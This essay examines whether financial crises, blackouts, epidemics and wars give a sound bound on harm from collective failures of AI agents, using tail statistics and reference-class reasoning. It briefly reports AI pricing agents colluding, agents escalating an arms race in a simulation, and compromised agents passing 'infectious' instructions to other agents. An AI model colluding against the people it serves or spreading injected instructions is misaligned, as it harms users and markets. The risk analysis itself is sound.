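# Which past collective failures are fair precedents for failures among AI agents

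## The argument that past crises bound the harm from AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as placing orders, changing code or sending messages. An AI agent ecosystem is a large number of agents, with one owner or many, whose actions affect one another through messages, markets or shared computer systems. Such ecosystems can fail in ways that no single agent would, and some people estimate how bad those failures could get by looking at financial crises, blackouts, epidemics and other disasters in which many parts of a system failed together.

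Ecosystems of AI agents already exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. By the middle of 2026, people were also giving their personal agents free rein on social networks where humans could only watch. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover agents, reports that these agents, among other things, started an alleged religion, complained that humans were observing them, and gave one another legal advice on handling their users' requests. Many agents also share an underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the Federal Reserve, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when the actions of such agents interact, the risk of the whole population matters more than the risk of any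 single deployment, a distinction familiar from banks.

An emergent collective failure is harm that arises from the interaction of many agents and that nobody would predict from any one of them alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which many consumer agents shop for electricity among a few suppliers offering much the same service. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and because the agents reason alike, they all switch to it at once. The surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents move together to the next-cheapest supplier, which raises its price in turn. Each agent has done what its user wanted, and testing one alone would reveal no fault. Demand still swings from supplier to supplier, and if the swings grow instead of merely repeating, the market can crash.

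### How agents fail together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens among agents with the same goal. In one of their experiments, one model was trained on American driving rules, under which cars yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. This includes a depleted fishery as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation between agents when everyone else needs them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with only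 two stations, adoption raised margins by 28 percent.

Seven risk factors can contribute to any of these failure modes. Agents may hold private information (information asymmetries), or a small change may spread through the connections between them (network effects). Competition and training may favour bad dispositions (selection pressures). Agents that keep adapting to one another may set off runaway feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). They may be unable to make credible promises, or able to make credible threats (commitment and trust). A group may acquire goals or abilities that no member has (emergent agency), and attackers gain new ways to break into the system (multi-agent security).

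Most of the historical comparisons appear under two of the seven risk factors. On network effects, Hammond and colleagues cite blackouts, flash crashes, ecosystem collapse and political unrest as cases in which a system behaves differently once it is part of a network. On destabilising dynamics, they note that feedback loops can lead to financial crashes, military conflicts and ecological disasters, and they use the flash crash of 2010 as their case study. Under the heading of conflict, they describe an experiment in which language models, each in charge of an imaginary nation, began an arms race from a neutral start. They also borrow a term from disease, "infectious", for instructions that one compromised agent passes to the next.

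### The argument from precedent

Hammond and colleagues offer these comparisons as warnings. The same comparisons can also serve as the opening premise of an argument for reassurance:

1. When many AI agents fail together, they do so by known dynamics, such as feedback loops, cascades, contagion and escalation.
2. Those dynamics have a historical record.
3. Nothing in that record came near ending humanity.
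4. So the harm from a collective failure of AI agents is probably bounded, at a level well short of human extinction.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a working page that Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote for the research group's wiki in 2024, states the third step bluntly. The page first presents the argument that advanced AI may create or worsen situations where competition drives agents to outcomes against their own interests. In one example, firms already ignore the side effects of their pesticides because their rivals do. If AI helps them search for new products, competition could push all of them towards pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace back to the maker. The first counterargument on the page is that AI may make such dynamics worse on balance, but the scale is still not obviously existential: "We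 do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad." The second is that AI could just as well improve matters, for example by showing the parties to an arms race more clearly who is ahead, since uncertainty about who will win drives races.

AI Impacts claims only that an existential outcome is not obvious, which is weaker than claiming that a bound exists. The fourth step requires the stronger claim. It also requires a theory of how the worst case on record relates to what could still happen, which is the subject of tail statistics.

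The same history supports a much gloomier reading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the 2010 crash as a small-scale example of how a system of automated traders can cross a threshold and collapse faster than people can respond, and says that more catastrophic versions could unfold in several domains at once. On this reading, past crises are early samples of the possible harm, while readers who accept the fourth step take them to show something close to its full range. Both sides accept the first two steps, so they cannot be disagreeing about whether AI agents resemble markets or epidemics at all.

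The argument depends partly on its second step, which refers to "a historical record" as if there were only one. Blackouts and plagues have separate records, and the worst plagues did far more harm than the worst blackouts, so the bound depends on which record is chosen.

### Five records and an older habit of comparing them

A reference class is a set of past events used to estimate the outcome of a new one. For failures among AI agents, there are five main candidates. In a financial crisis, losses spread from firm to firm through debts and falling prices. In a power grid failure, the load of a broken line or generator shifts onto the parts still working, which may then fail too. In an epidemic, a pathogen copies itself and spreads from host to host. In an ecological collapse, gradual pressure on a lake, forest or fishery leads to an abrupt change that is hard to reverse. In a war, the parties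 escalate as each tries to anticipate what the other will do.

Recent work on AI agents draws on several of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls bank runs, flash crashes and the 2008 mortgage crisis apt analogies, but it compares an insurer's greatest worry, a fast shift in the losses of a whole population of agents, to climate change, which is not one of the five. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adapts a model of biological population growth to examine whether collaborating agents can pass a critical number above which their population grows rapidly.

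Researchers were comparing the older fields with one another long before they considered AI agents. *Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* (2007), part of a conference volume from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports what ecologists and engineers told people concerned about banks. Simon Levin, an ecologist at Princeton, listed features that complex systems share. They respond disproportionately to disturbances and can settle into more than one stable state. They show hysteresis, meaning that they recover along a different path from the one they followed as they declined. They are also prone to contagion and to synchrony, in which individuals begin to act in unison and a collapse in one place becomes a collapse everywhere.

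According to the volume, one discipline can use another's experience by adapting its methods or by borrowing insights through analogy. "Perfect parallelism is not required" for analogy, so long as the aim is to stimulate fresh hypotheses. The argument from precedent instead borrows the size of past losses. A loose likeness does little damage in a hypothesis that somebody will test, but it can do more in a bound on harm, because people may rely on the bound precisely where they cannot test it.

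*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, a zoologist at Oxford, took the comparison furthest. It began with a result May had published in 1972, which showed that complexity could destabilize an ecosystem, though ecologists had once thought it protective. The result applies to large ecosystems assembled at random, in which every species would be stable on its own. If *m* is the average number of links per species and *a* their average strength, such a system becomes unstable once *ma*² exceeds 1. With 25 links per species, for instance, an average strength above 0.2 is enough.

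They then built a deliberately crude model in which banks lend to one another and each keeps some capital against losses. If a shock exceeds a bank's capital, the bank fails and its creditors lose what they lent. Losses passed on this way tend to fade. If the failed bank had ten creditors, each takes about a tenth of the loss, and each later round of losses shrinks by roughly the same factor. Shocks grow as they spread through a second channel, the sale of assets. A failing bank sells in a hurry, which lowers the price for every other bank that holds the same assets, and the discount gets steeper as more banks fail. The harm also doesn't fade in a third channel, where frightened banks call in or shorten their loans to one another and the borrowers then do the same.

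Haldane and May noted that today's ecosystems have survived a very long process of selection, whereas financial systems are young and governments prop up their largest firms. Systems of AI agents are younger still. The record of natural ecosystems therefore covers unusually hardy systems, and it may make a new, untested one look safer than it is.

### The reference class problem

Choosing among the five records raises an old problem in probability theory. The logician John Venn described it in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, in a passage that the blog page *Useful Pages* (2014) reproduces. Venn wrote that every individual thing or event has countless properties and may therefore count as "belonging to an indefinite number of different classes of things". His example was John Smith, a consumptive man from a northern climate. Some of Smith's classes are nested, since all men are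 vertebrates and all vertebrates are animals. But each of his accidental attributes puts him in a class that only partly overlaps the others. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that Smith, who is fifty, will reach sixty-one. English people of fifty have one survival rate and consumptives have another, and Smith is both English and consumptive.

Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works well enough when the classes are nested, but it gives no answer when two classes only partly overlap and nobody has statistics for the overlap. Reichenbach held that no formal solution exists in that case, and that anyone who wants to draw an inference has to learn more about the overlap.

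Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them pay. Ten attendees are boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if he is classed as an attendee, 0.1 as a scout and 0.33 as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule excludes 0.99 because the other two classes are narrower, but it doesn't determine whether to use 0.1 or 0.33.

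The head counts settle Alfred's case, although none of the rates does. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer is both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person in both groups, so he paid. This conclusion depends on the overlap between the groups, which is where Reichenbach told people to look.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide inference and decision. He separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of a single event really is, and it dissolves once one treats probability as a relation between an event and a condition. There is one probability that Alfred cheated given that he is a scout, another given that he is Canadian, and no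 further probability independent of such conditions. The epistemological problem remains, because a gatekeeper deciding whether to accuse Alfred still needs one of those probabilities and a reason for preferring it.

Forecasters who make many predictions can find and correct their errors. If two apparently well-supported models of hospital readmission disagree about a large group of patients, the outcomes for that group will show that at least one model is wrong. Roth and Tolbert show how to use the disagreement to correct it, but they concede that no similar method can correct a forecast about one individual. The worst failure that AI agents will ever produce is an individual case in this sense. Small failures may become common enough for people to score their forecasts of them, but a good score on those forecasts would not reduce the uncertainty about the worst failure.

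AI agents are in roughly the same position as Alfred before anyone counted the payers. They trade as firms do, pass instructions along in a way that resembles infection, and compete somewhat as states do. There are no statistics for the narrowest class, catastrophic failures of AI agent ecosystems, because none has occurred.

### Mechanism match

Surface similarity is a poor guide to a failure's class, because a failure that "spreads like contagion" may get better or worse. In Haldane and May's banking network, "contagion" describes both loan losses that fade and price falls that grow, even on the same day. Spreading stress can also reduce the risk of collapse, as when part of a power grid fails and operators manage to distribute its load widely enough across the network.

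The physicist Neil Johnson raised this objection as soon as Haldane and May's comparison of banks with food webs appeared. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* (2011), he wrote that tiny changes in the assumptions of a complex-system model, or in what counts as a node, a link or "infectious", can turn a stable result into an unstable one. A paper plane helps explain how real planes fly, but nobody would board one the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux defended Haldane and May in a companion piece. He argued that units with structurally similar connections may behave similarly as a whole even in very different fields, though he did not equate banks with predators and prey. He also wanted measurements of how trading in complex derivatives actually shapes the network. The two disagree about how far to trust the comparison, but both ask for evidence about the system itself to justify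 it.

Haldane and May also have a toy calculation about uniformity that seems to fit AI agents, though a surface likeness can distort an estimate. Take *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset, each with a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, the probability that all of them fail is ε^*N*. If every bank spreads its money evenly over all the assets, any one bank fails with probability *N*^*N* ε^*N* / *N*!, and because the banks are identical they all fail together. For five banks and an ε of 1 percent, spreading the money cuts the risk to a single bank from one in a hundred to about 2.6 in a billion, but makes the collapse of all five 26 times as likely. With ten banks the multiple is above 2,700.

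The comparison with banks only partly fits shared-model correlation, the tendency of agents built on the same or similar models to act, and err, alike. Uniformity raises the risk to the whole system in both cases. But the banks became uniform by diversifying, which made each of them much safer, and agents get no such benefit from sharing a model. If a trigger that makes the model fail has a 1 percent probability of occurring, and five agents running on that model all meet it when it occurs, they fail together with a probability of 1 percent, nearly four million times the figure for the five identical banks.

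Mechanism match is the degree to which the causal steps that produced harm in a past class are also present among AI agents. Five questions bring those steps out:

1. What spreads? It may be a financial loss, an electrical load, a pathogen, a decision or a piece of text.
2. Through what link does it spread? A debt, a wire, a cough and a message differ in speed and in how easily someone can cut them.
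3. What amplifies it?
4. What limits it? This includes brakes, such as capital, circuit breakers and immunity, and also the ceiling, the most that there is to lose.
5. Who or what suffers the harm?

Agents can act alike because they copy one another, a loop that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes as a route to systemic failure. They can also act alike without communicating, because they share a model and receive the same input. The two cases look the same from outside. Barriers between groups of agents would slow the copying, but on Nagaraj and Lee's analysis they leave a minimum level of risk from the shared exposure, and only preventing the fault or severing that exposure would lower it.

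The questions have fairly clear answers for the electricity shoppers. A price signal spreads through the market, and the sellers' repricing and the agents' uniform response together amplify it. Things like exit fees and the suppliers' capacity would limit it, and the customers pay. This is close to a financial panic, though without the debts that turn a panic into a wave of bankruptcies. With the infectious instructions, a text spreads by message, each compromised agent amplifies it by forwarding it, and differences between models may limit it if they keep the attack from working on the next agent. That looks much more like an epidemic. Both failures can occur in one ecosystem, so the class has to be chosen for each way of failing, and there may be no single class for AI agents as such. A bound on everything that agents might do together would then have to come from the worst of the matching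 classes, since an average over them would not be an upper limit.

When AI agents only partly match a past class of failures, the record of that class can also mislead. It understates the harm they could do if they have the class's amplifier but lack its brake, and overstates that harm if they lack the amplifier.

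## How a record of past disasters becomes a bound

The conclusion of the argument from precedent is that the harm is "probably bounded", but "bound" can mean three quantities. The worst case on record is the largest harm yet observed in a class of events. An exceedance level is the size of harm that an event has a stated probability of exceeding, such as one in a hundred. A ceiling is the most that could be lost, such as the whole population or the whole grid.

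The worst case on record, the ceiling, and the level that one event in a thousand exceeds can be far apart. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 armed conflicts from the past two thousand years. The worst case on record, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 percent of the people then alive. The ceiling is everyone, or 7.2 billion people in 2015. The level that one war in a thousand exceeds has to be estimated with a statistical model, because 565 wars are too few to measure it directly.

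An argument equivocates when it establishes a figure in one sense and then uses it in another. "No war has killed more than a fifth of humanity" is a statement about history. "A war is very unlikely to kill more than a fifth" gives an exceedance level, which has to be derived from a probability distribution. "A war cannot kill more than a fifth" would be true only if there were a ceiling at that height, and there isn't one. The argument from precedent equivocates when it moves from its third step, that nothing on record came near ending humanity, to its fourth, which is a claim about an exceedance level. Anyone who then leaves extinction out of their plans altogether is treating the figure as a ceiling.

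Even a correct exceedance level is only partly reassuring, because it applies to one event at a time. If each event has a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding some level, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent events exceeds it is 63 percent. Anyone using such a level for AI agents also needs to estimate how many collective failures will occur.

### How soon a record falls

Estimating how long a worst case is likely to stand takes almost no statistics. Suppose there have been *n* events and the next one is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 sizes is equally probable. The largest is then equally likely to be in any position, so the next event will be the largest with probability 1/(*n* + 1). *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of the subject, calls this the stick-shuffling argument: if someone lays out sticks of different lengths in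 random order, the last is as likely as any other to be the longest.

The same reasoning covers a longer future. The probability that at least one of the next *m* events sets a new record is *m*/(*n* + *m*), because this happens exactly when the largest of all *n* + *m* events is among the last *m*. With 20 past events, the probability is one half over the next 20 events and 90 percent over the next 180. To be 95 percent sure that none of the next *m* events will exceed the worst so far, we need 19*m* past events, so a list of 20 disasters supports that confidence for only about one more event.

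These results hold for any distribution of sizes, provided there are no ties and the sizes are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a strong condition. It requires that someone who saw all the sizes without their dates would have no reason to expect the large ones to come late. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy it, but a series with a trend does not. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) compares the simple rule with the case of a steady drift. When the climate warms, heat records are broken more often than the rule predicts.

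Growth has a similar effect. Suppose that each event is the worst of a number of independent draws, and that this number doubles from one event to the next because the system is growing. The latest event then accounts for about half of all the draws so far, so it has about a one-half chance of setting a record, however long the list is. A population of AI agents that grows quickly between failures would be closer to this case than to a shuffled set of sticks.

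Exchangeability can also depend on the unit of measurement. The worst event in Cirillo and Taleb's data is the Three Kingdoms wars if measured by share of the world's population, but the Second World War, with about 73 million deaths, if measured by number killed. Deaths and shares cannot both be exchangeable while the population grows.

Counting the records, meaning events larger than all earlier ones, helps check whether a series is exchangeable, with every ordering equally likely. An exchangeable series of *n* events contains on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* records, counting the first event as one, which is about seven for 565 events. Cirillo and Taleb plotted the records in their data and judged the pattern compatible with independent draws from one distribution. The check is weak because the count typically varies by two or three in either direction by chance alone.

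### How far the next record may lie beyond the last

The record rule gives the probability of a new worst case but not its size. For that, one needs the shape of the tail, meaning the part of the distribution that covers large, rare events. Researchers often describe the tail of disaster data with a power law. Above some threshold *u*,

P(harm above *x*) = (*x*/*u*)^(−*a*),

where *a* is the tail index. A smaller *a* means that very large events are more common. Solving for *x* gives the level that an event exceeds with probability *p*, which is *u* × *p*^(−1/*a*). The one-in-1,000 level is therefore 10^(1/*a*) times the one-in-100 level. Both probabilities refer to events that have already passed the threshold, not to years.

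| Tail index *a* | Density exponent | One-in-100 level | One-in-1,000 level | Ratio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10,000*u* | 1,000,000*u* | 100 | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 100*u* | 1,000*u* | 10 | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 10*u* | 32*u* | 3.2 | 2*u* |

With an exponential tail, which falls off much faster, the distance above the threshold would grow by only half between the two levels.

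The tail index, *a*, also determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. If an event exceeds the previous worst case, the probability that it is at least ten times as large is 10^(−*a*). That probability is only 1 percent when *a* is 2, but it is 32 percent when *a* is 0.5, which makes the old worst case a poor guide even to the new record's order of magnitude.

The table includes the second column because papers report the exponent differently. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses the exponent of the probability density, *a* + 1, and notes that it typically lies between 2 and 3, so *a* typically lies between 1 and 2. Cirillo and Taleb report a shape parameter equal to 1/*a*. A reader who mistakes a density exponent of 2 for the tail index will calculate that the one-in-1,000 level is 3.2 times the one-in-100 level, when it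 is 10 times that level.

### Infinite averages and the ceiling

When *a* is 1 or less, the average harm is infinite. To see why, take *a* = 1 and divide the possible sizes into tenfold bands, from *u* to 10*u*, from 10*u* to 100*u*, and so on. Events in each band are ten times larger than those in the band below and ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about 2.3*u*. There are infinitely many bands, so the sum grows without limit. When *a* is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

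Average harm cannot be infinite in reality, because there is only so much to lose. Setting a ceiling *H* on the harm makes the average finite, but the average then depends on *H*. If *H* is a million times the threshold *u*, and events that would have exceeded *H* count as exactly *H*, the average is about 15*u* for an *a* of 1 and about 2,000*u* for an *a* of 0.5. Doubling *H* raises the first average by 5 percent and the second by 41 percent.

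The average of past events is a bad substitute because the tail is so heavy that a single new event can raise the average sharply. Before that event, the average will usually be too low.

Cirillo and Taleb faced this problem with wars, where their fit gives an *a* of about 0.6. They point out that if the average really were infinite, the annihilation of humanity would be only a matter of time. Their solution is to build the ceiling into the data before fitting the tail. If *Y* is the number of deaths, *L* the threshold and *H* the world population, they replace *Y* with

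φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)).

The transformation barely changes the figures for ordinary wars. A war that killed 1 percent of humanity becomes one of 1.005 percent, and the worst on record goes from 19 percent to 21. The transformed values grow without limit as losses approach the ceiling, *H*. A loss of half of humanity becomes 69 percent, a loss of 99 percent becomes 461 percent, and the loss of everyone becomes infinite. Because the transformed data have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary heavy tail to them, then reverse the transformation to get a distribution that stops at *H*. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015), a companion paper on the general method, contrasts this with cutting the tail off at *H*. Their transformation is smooth, which lets them use the standard theory of extremes.

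The resulting average, called the shadow mean, is 36.9 million deaths per war for wars with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015. The plain average of the same wars is 17.7 million, less than half that. Raising the ceiling *H* from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million, so moderate errors in the ceiling don't matter much here.

The shape of the tail matters more. By the fitted curve, roughly half or more of the shadow mean comes from wars worse than any in the data. The calculation assumes that the pattern among smaller wars continues from 19 percent to 100, which the method cannot confirm. The method does show that a past average can understate the expected harm by a factor of two even when the list contains no mistakes.

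### Fitting a tail to a short list

For a long time, researchers usually estimated the exponent from the slope of a straight line fitted to a histogram on logarithmic scales. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial data points from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. One common version gave 0.39, which implies that the one-in-1,000 level is about 370 times the one-in-100 level, when the true ratio is 4.6. The method's own error estimate did not show that the result was so far off.

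They recommend a procedure in three stages. It begins with the threshold and the exponent. For any threshold *u* with *n* events above it, the best estimate is

*a* = *n* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ/*u*),

so the tail index is one divided by the average logarithmic distance of the events above the threshold. To choose the threshold, one tries many values and keeps the one for which the fitted curve stays closest to the data.

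The next stage tests whether a power law is plausible. Researchers generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit a power law to each, and count how many lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if a tenth or fewer do. The last stage compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve. Researchers check which distribution makes the observed data more likely and whether the difference could be due to chance.

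They applied this to 24 data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. They could firmly reject the power law for seven. Of the remaining 17, only the frequency of words in English text supported it convincingly over every alternative. For most of the others, including wars and blackouts, a log-normal distribution was also plausible.

Short lists make this harder. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a usable exponent needs at least about 50 events above the threshold, and the lists for wars and blackouts contained only 70 and 59 such events. The standard error of *a* is roughly *a*/√*n*. With 50 events and an estimate of 1, the 95 percent range for *a* is about 0.7 to 1.3, so the ratio between the one-in-1,000 and one-in-100 levels could be anywhere from 6 to 24. With 500 events, that ratio would range from 8 to 13. Both calculations treat the threshold as known, but in practice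 uncertainty about the threshold adds further error.

They also assume that the tail is a power law. With 100 data points or fewer, the test typically fails to reject a power law even when the data come from an exponential or log-normal distribution. One of Clauset and colleagues' artificial examples is exponential above a threshold of 15, with an average excess of 8. A power law fitted to a large sample from it would have a tail index of about 2.6. That would put the one-in-1,000 level at about 206 instead of the true 70, and the one-in-a-million level at about 2,800 instead of 126. This mistake exaggerates the danger, but fitting too thin a tail to heavy-tailed data would understate it. As Clauset and colleagues note, two curves can be indistinguishable over the range of the data and still give enormously different answers far beyond it.

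An exceedance level estimated from a short list of disasters depends partly on which curve the analyst fits. A theory of how the harm spreads can help justify that choice, which is another reason to examine mechanisms before applying figures from past disasters to AI agents.

### Records that only survivors keep

A human record of disasters cannot include one that killed everybody, since nobody would be left to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of the worst catastrophes. The title refers to the part of history that no observer could find in their own past.

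Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. In some period a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. Among the worlds that still contain observers, the fraction with a catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, that fraction is 1/11, and the real probability is 5.5 times larger than that. As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. They conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and giant solar flares.

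If they are right, the third step of the argument from precedent is almost worthless, because humans would find no human extinction in their past no matter how dangerous the world had been.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survival is also evidence, because a long unbroken history is much more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives after a long series of generations, each with the same unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and can count the past ones. Thomas argues that Jack should estimate the chance of an eruption from how often eruptions have happened, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin from past flips.

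Suppose there have been 110 generations and ten eruptions, each of which had a 90 percent chance of ending all life. The observed frequency is 1/11 per generation. If the true chance were 1/2, survivors would typically see about that frequency, which gives the factor of 5.5. Given survival, ten eruptions are about 800,000 times more probable if the chance is 1/2 than if it is 1/11. But surviving all 110 generations is about 3 × 10²⁴ times more probable if the chance is 1/11. Surviving and seeing ten eruptions is therefore about 4 × 10¹⁸ times more probable if the chance is 1/11.

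The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the comparison, because once the number of eruptions is known, the probability that humanity survived all of them depends on *Q* and not on how likely eruptions were. Thomas compares this to a man tossing a coin beside his dog, which sometimes barks when it sees heads but this time never does. If the man has counted the heads himself, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

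One might object that Jack, unlike the man with the coin, could not have observed the alternative. Thomas answers with Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance and could have discovered that life there had ended. She and Jack know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, regardless of who could have observed something else. This answer relies on a view about how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which Thomas acknowledges is controversial.

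In a forum discussion of the paper under Rose's (2024) post, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, commenters tested whether different assumptions would support the anthropic shadow. In one example, the risk of extinction per period is either 1/2 or 1/10, with even odds, and observers have survived one period. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to 36 percent, while a full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50 percent. Lukas Finnveden found that the figure is 38.5 percent if there are two planets and one assumes that one is a random member of all the observers who exist. Trammell attributed even this small difference from ordinary updating to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will be. The full effect would require a rule for reasoning about one's place in time that, as far as Trammell knew, nobody defends.

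Thomas's reply refutes the claim that survival carries no information. People may count humanity's past survival as evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many disasters humanity has survived. Jack knows how deadly an eruption is, and real forecasters usually don't. If humanity has survived *k* comparable disasters and has no other information, it can exclude only survival chances below 0.05^(1/*k*) at the 95 percent level. For two disasters that threshold is 22 percent, so each could still have had a three-in-four chance of killing everyone. Surviving twenty disasters would exclude only a chance of extinction above 14 percent per event. This limit comes from the small sample, so it would apply to Jill just as much.

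The record rule also needs a correction, because the events on a list kept by survivors are exchangeable only with future events that leave survivors. If each new event has a probability ε of killing everyone, the chance that the next one sets a record is ε + (1 − ε)/(*n* + 1). With 20 past events and an ε of 1 percent, the chance is 5.7 percent instead of 4.8 percent. The correction hardly matters for blackouts and bank failures, where ε is close to zero, but it may matter for epidemics and wars.

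Deciding what counts as a comparable trial is harder for dangers that people create. Ćirković and colleagues remark that we can generally learn little about those from the deep past. Humanity has lived through many supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts but no catastrophic failure of an AI agent ecosystem, so surviving those natural disasters is evidence about AI failures only to the extent that their mechanisms match.

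## Financial crises: losses that spread through prices and debts

In a financial crisis, many firms become unable to pay their debts or unwilling to keep lending, and each firm's troubles add to the others'. Losses can spread through unpaid debts and hurried asset sales, as in Haldane and May's model. They can also spread through runs, in which depositors withdraw their money because they fear the bank will run out, and may cause it to run out. Some AI agents could take part in all three, but many could not take part in any, because they have no debts, assets or deposits to manage.

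### Unpaid debts

When several firms owe money to one another, it can be hard to tell which of them are bankrupt. What one firm can pay depends on what it receives from the others, and what they can pay may depend on the first. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe solved this problem in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001). In their model, a firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to what it owes each of them. If firm *i* has total debts *D*ᵢ and outside assets *e*ᵢ, its payment *p*ᵢ is

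*p*ᵢ = min(*D*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ⱼᵢ *p*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼᵢ is the share of firm *j*'s debts that it owes to firm *i*. To find all the payments, one first assumes that everybody pays in full and looks for firms that would fail even then. One then reduces their payments to what they can afford and checks whether the shortfall brings down anyone else. Every further round has to add a new failure, so with *n* firms the procedure stops after at most *n* rounds.

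Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes its depositors 8. Their outside assets are 4, 3 and 1. A can pay only 4, so B has 7 and is 3 short. C receives that 7, adds its own 1, and pays its depositors in full. The shortfall shrinks from 6 to 3 to nothing because B and C each started with assets worth 3 more than their debts, which absorbed part of the loss. Debts in this model can pass on losses but cannot create them, which is why the loan losses in Haldane and May's banking network faded as they spread. The total loss can grow only if something else destroys value along the way, such as legal costs or a hurried sale.

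If an AI agent spends its owner's money and owes nothing, its owner bears the loss when it fails, and the loss spreads further only if the owner then defaults on a debt. Agents that lent to one another, or sold one another services on credit, would form the kind of network that Eisenberg and Noe described, in which one default could cause others.

### Forced selling

Hurried sales can make a loss grow. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 95. Its equity, the owners' share, is 5, so its assets are 20 times its equity, the highest ratio that its lenders or its own rules allow. If prices fall by 1 percent, the assets are worth 99 and the equity is 4, which supports assets of only 80. The firm then has to sell assets worth 19, almost a fifth of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

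The sale lowers the price again. If selling 19 pushes it down by another 0.5 percent, the remaining assets are worth 79.6 and the equity 3.6. The firm can now hold only 72, so it sells 7.6 more. By the time the process settles, prices have fallen by about 1.8 percent in total and the firm has sold nearly a third of its assets. In a thinner market, where the first sale lowered the price by 1 percent instead of 0.5, the total fall would be 3.8 percent and the firm would sell more than half of its assets.

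In general, if each fall causes another κ times as large, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the first. That multiple is 2 when κ is 0.5 and 20 when κ is 0.95. When κ is 1 or more, the falls continue until something outside the loop stops them. Engineers use nearly the same arithmetic for cascading blackouts, where κ is the average number of further failures that one failure causes, called the branching ratio.

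Debt is one source of this pressure, and a rule to sell when prices fall is another. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI agents that manage people's savings, gives two examples. In October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold shares as prices fell to limit the loss. In August 2007, hedge funds that used similar quantitative methods reduced their positions at the same time. The funds of 1987 were following a formula whether or not a lender was pressing them, and an AI agent with no debts can follow the same kind of formula.

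### Runs

A bank can also fail when its investments are sound, as Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In a version of their argument with simple numbers, a hundred people deposit $1 each, and the bank puts the money into projects that return $1.50 per dollar if left to finish but only $1 if sold early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever remains at the end among those who wait.

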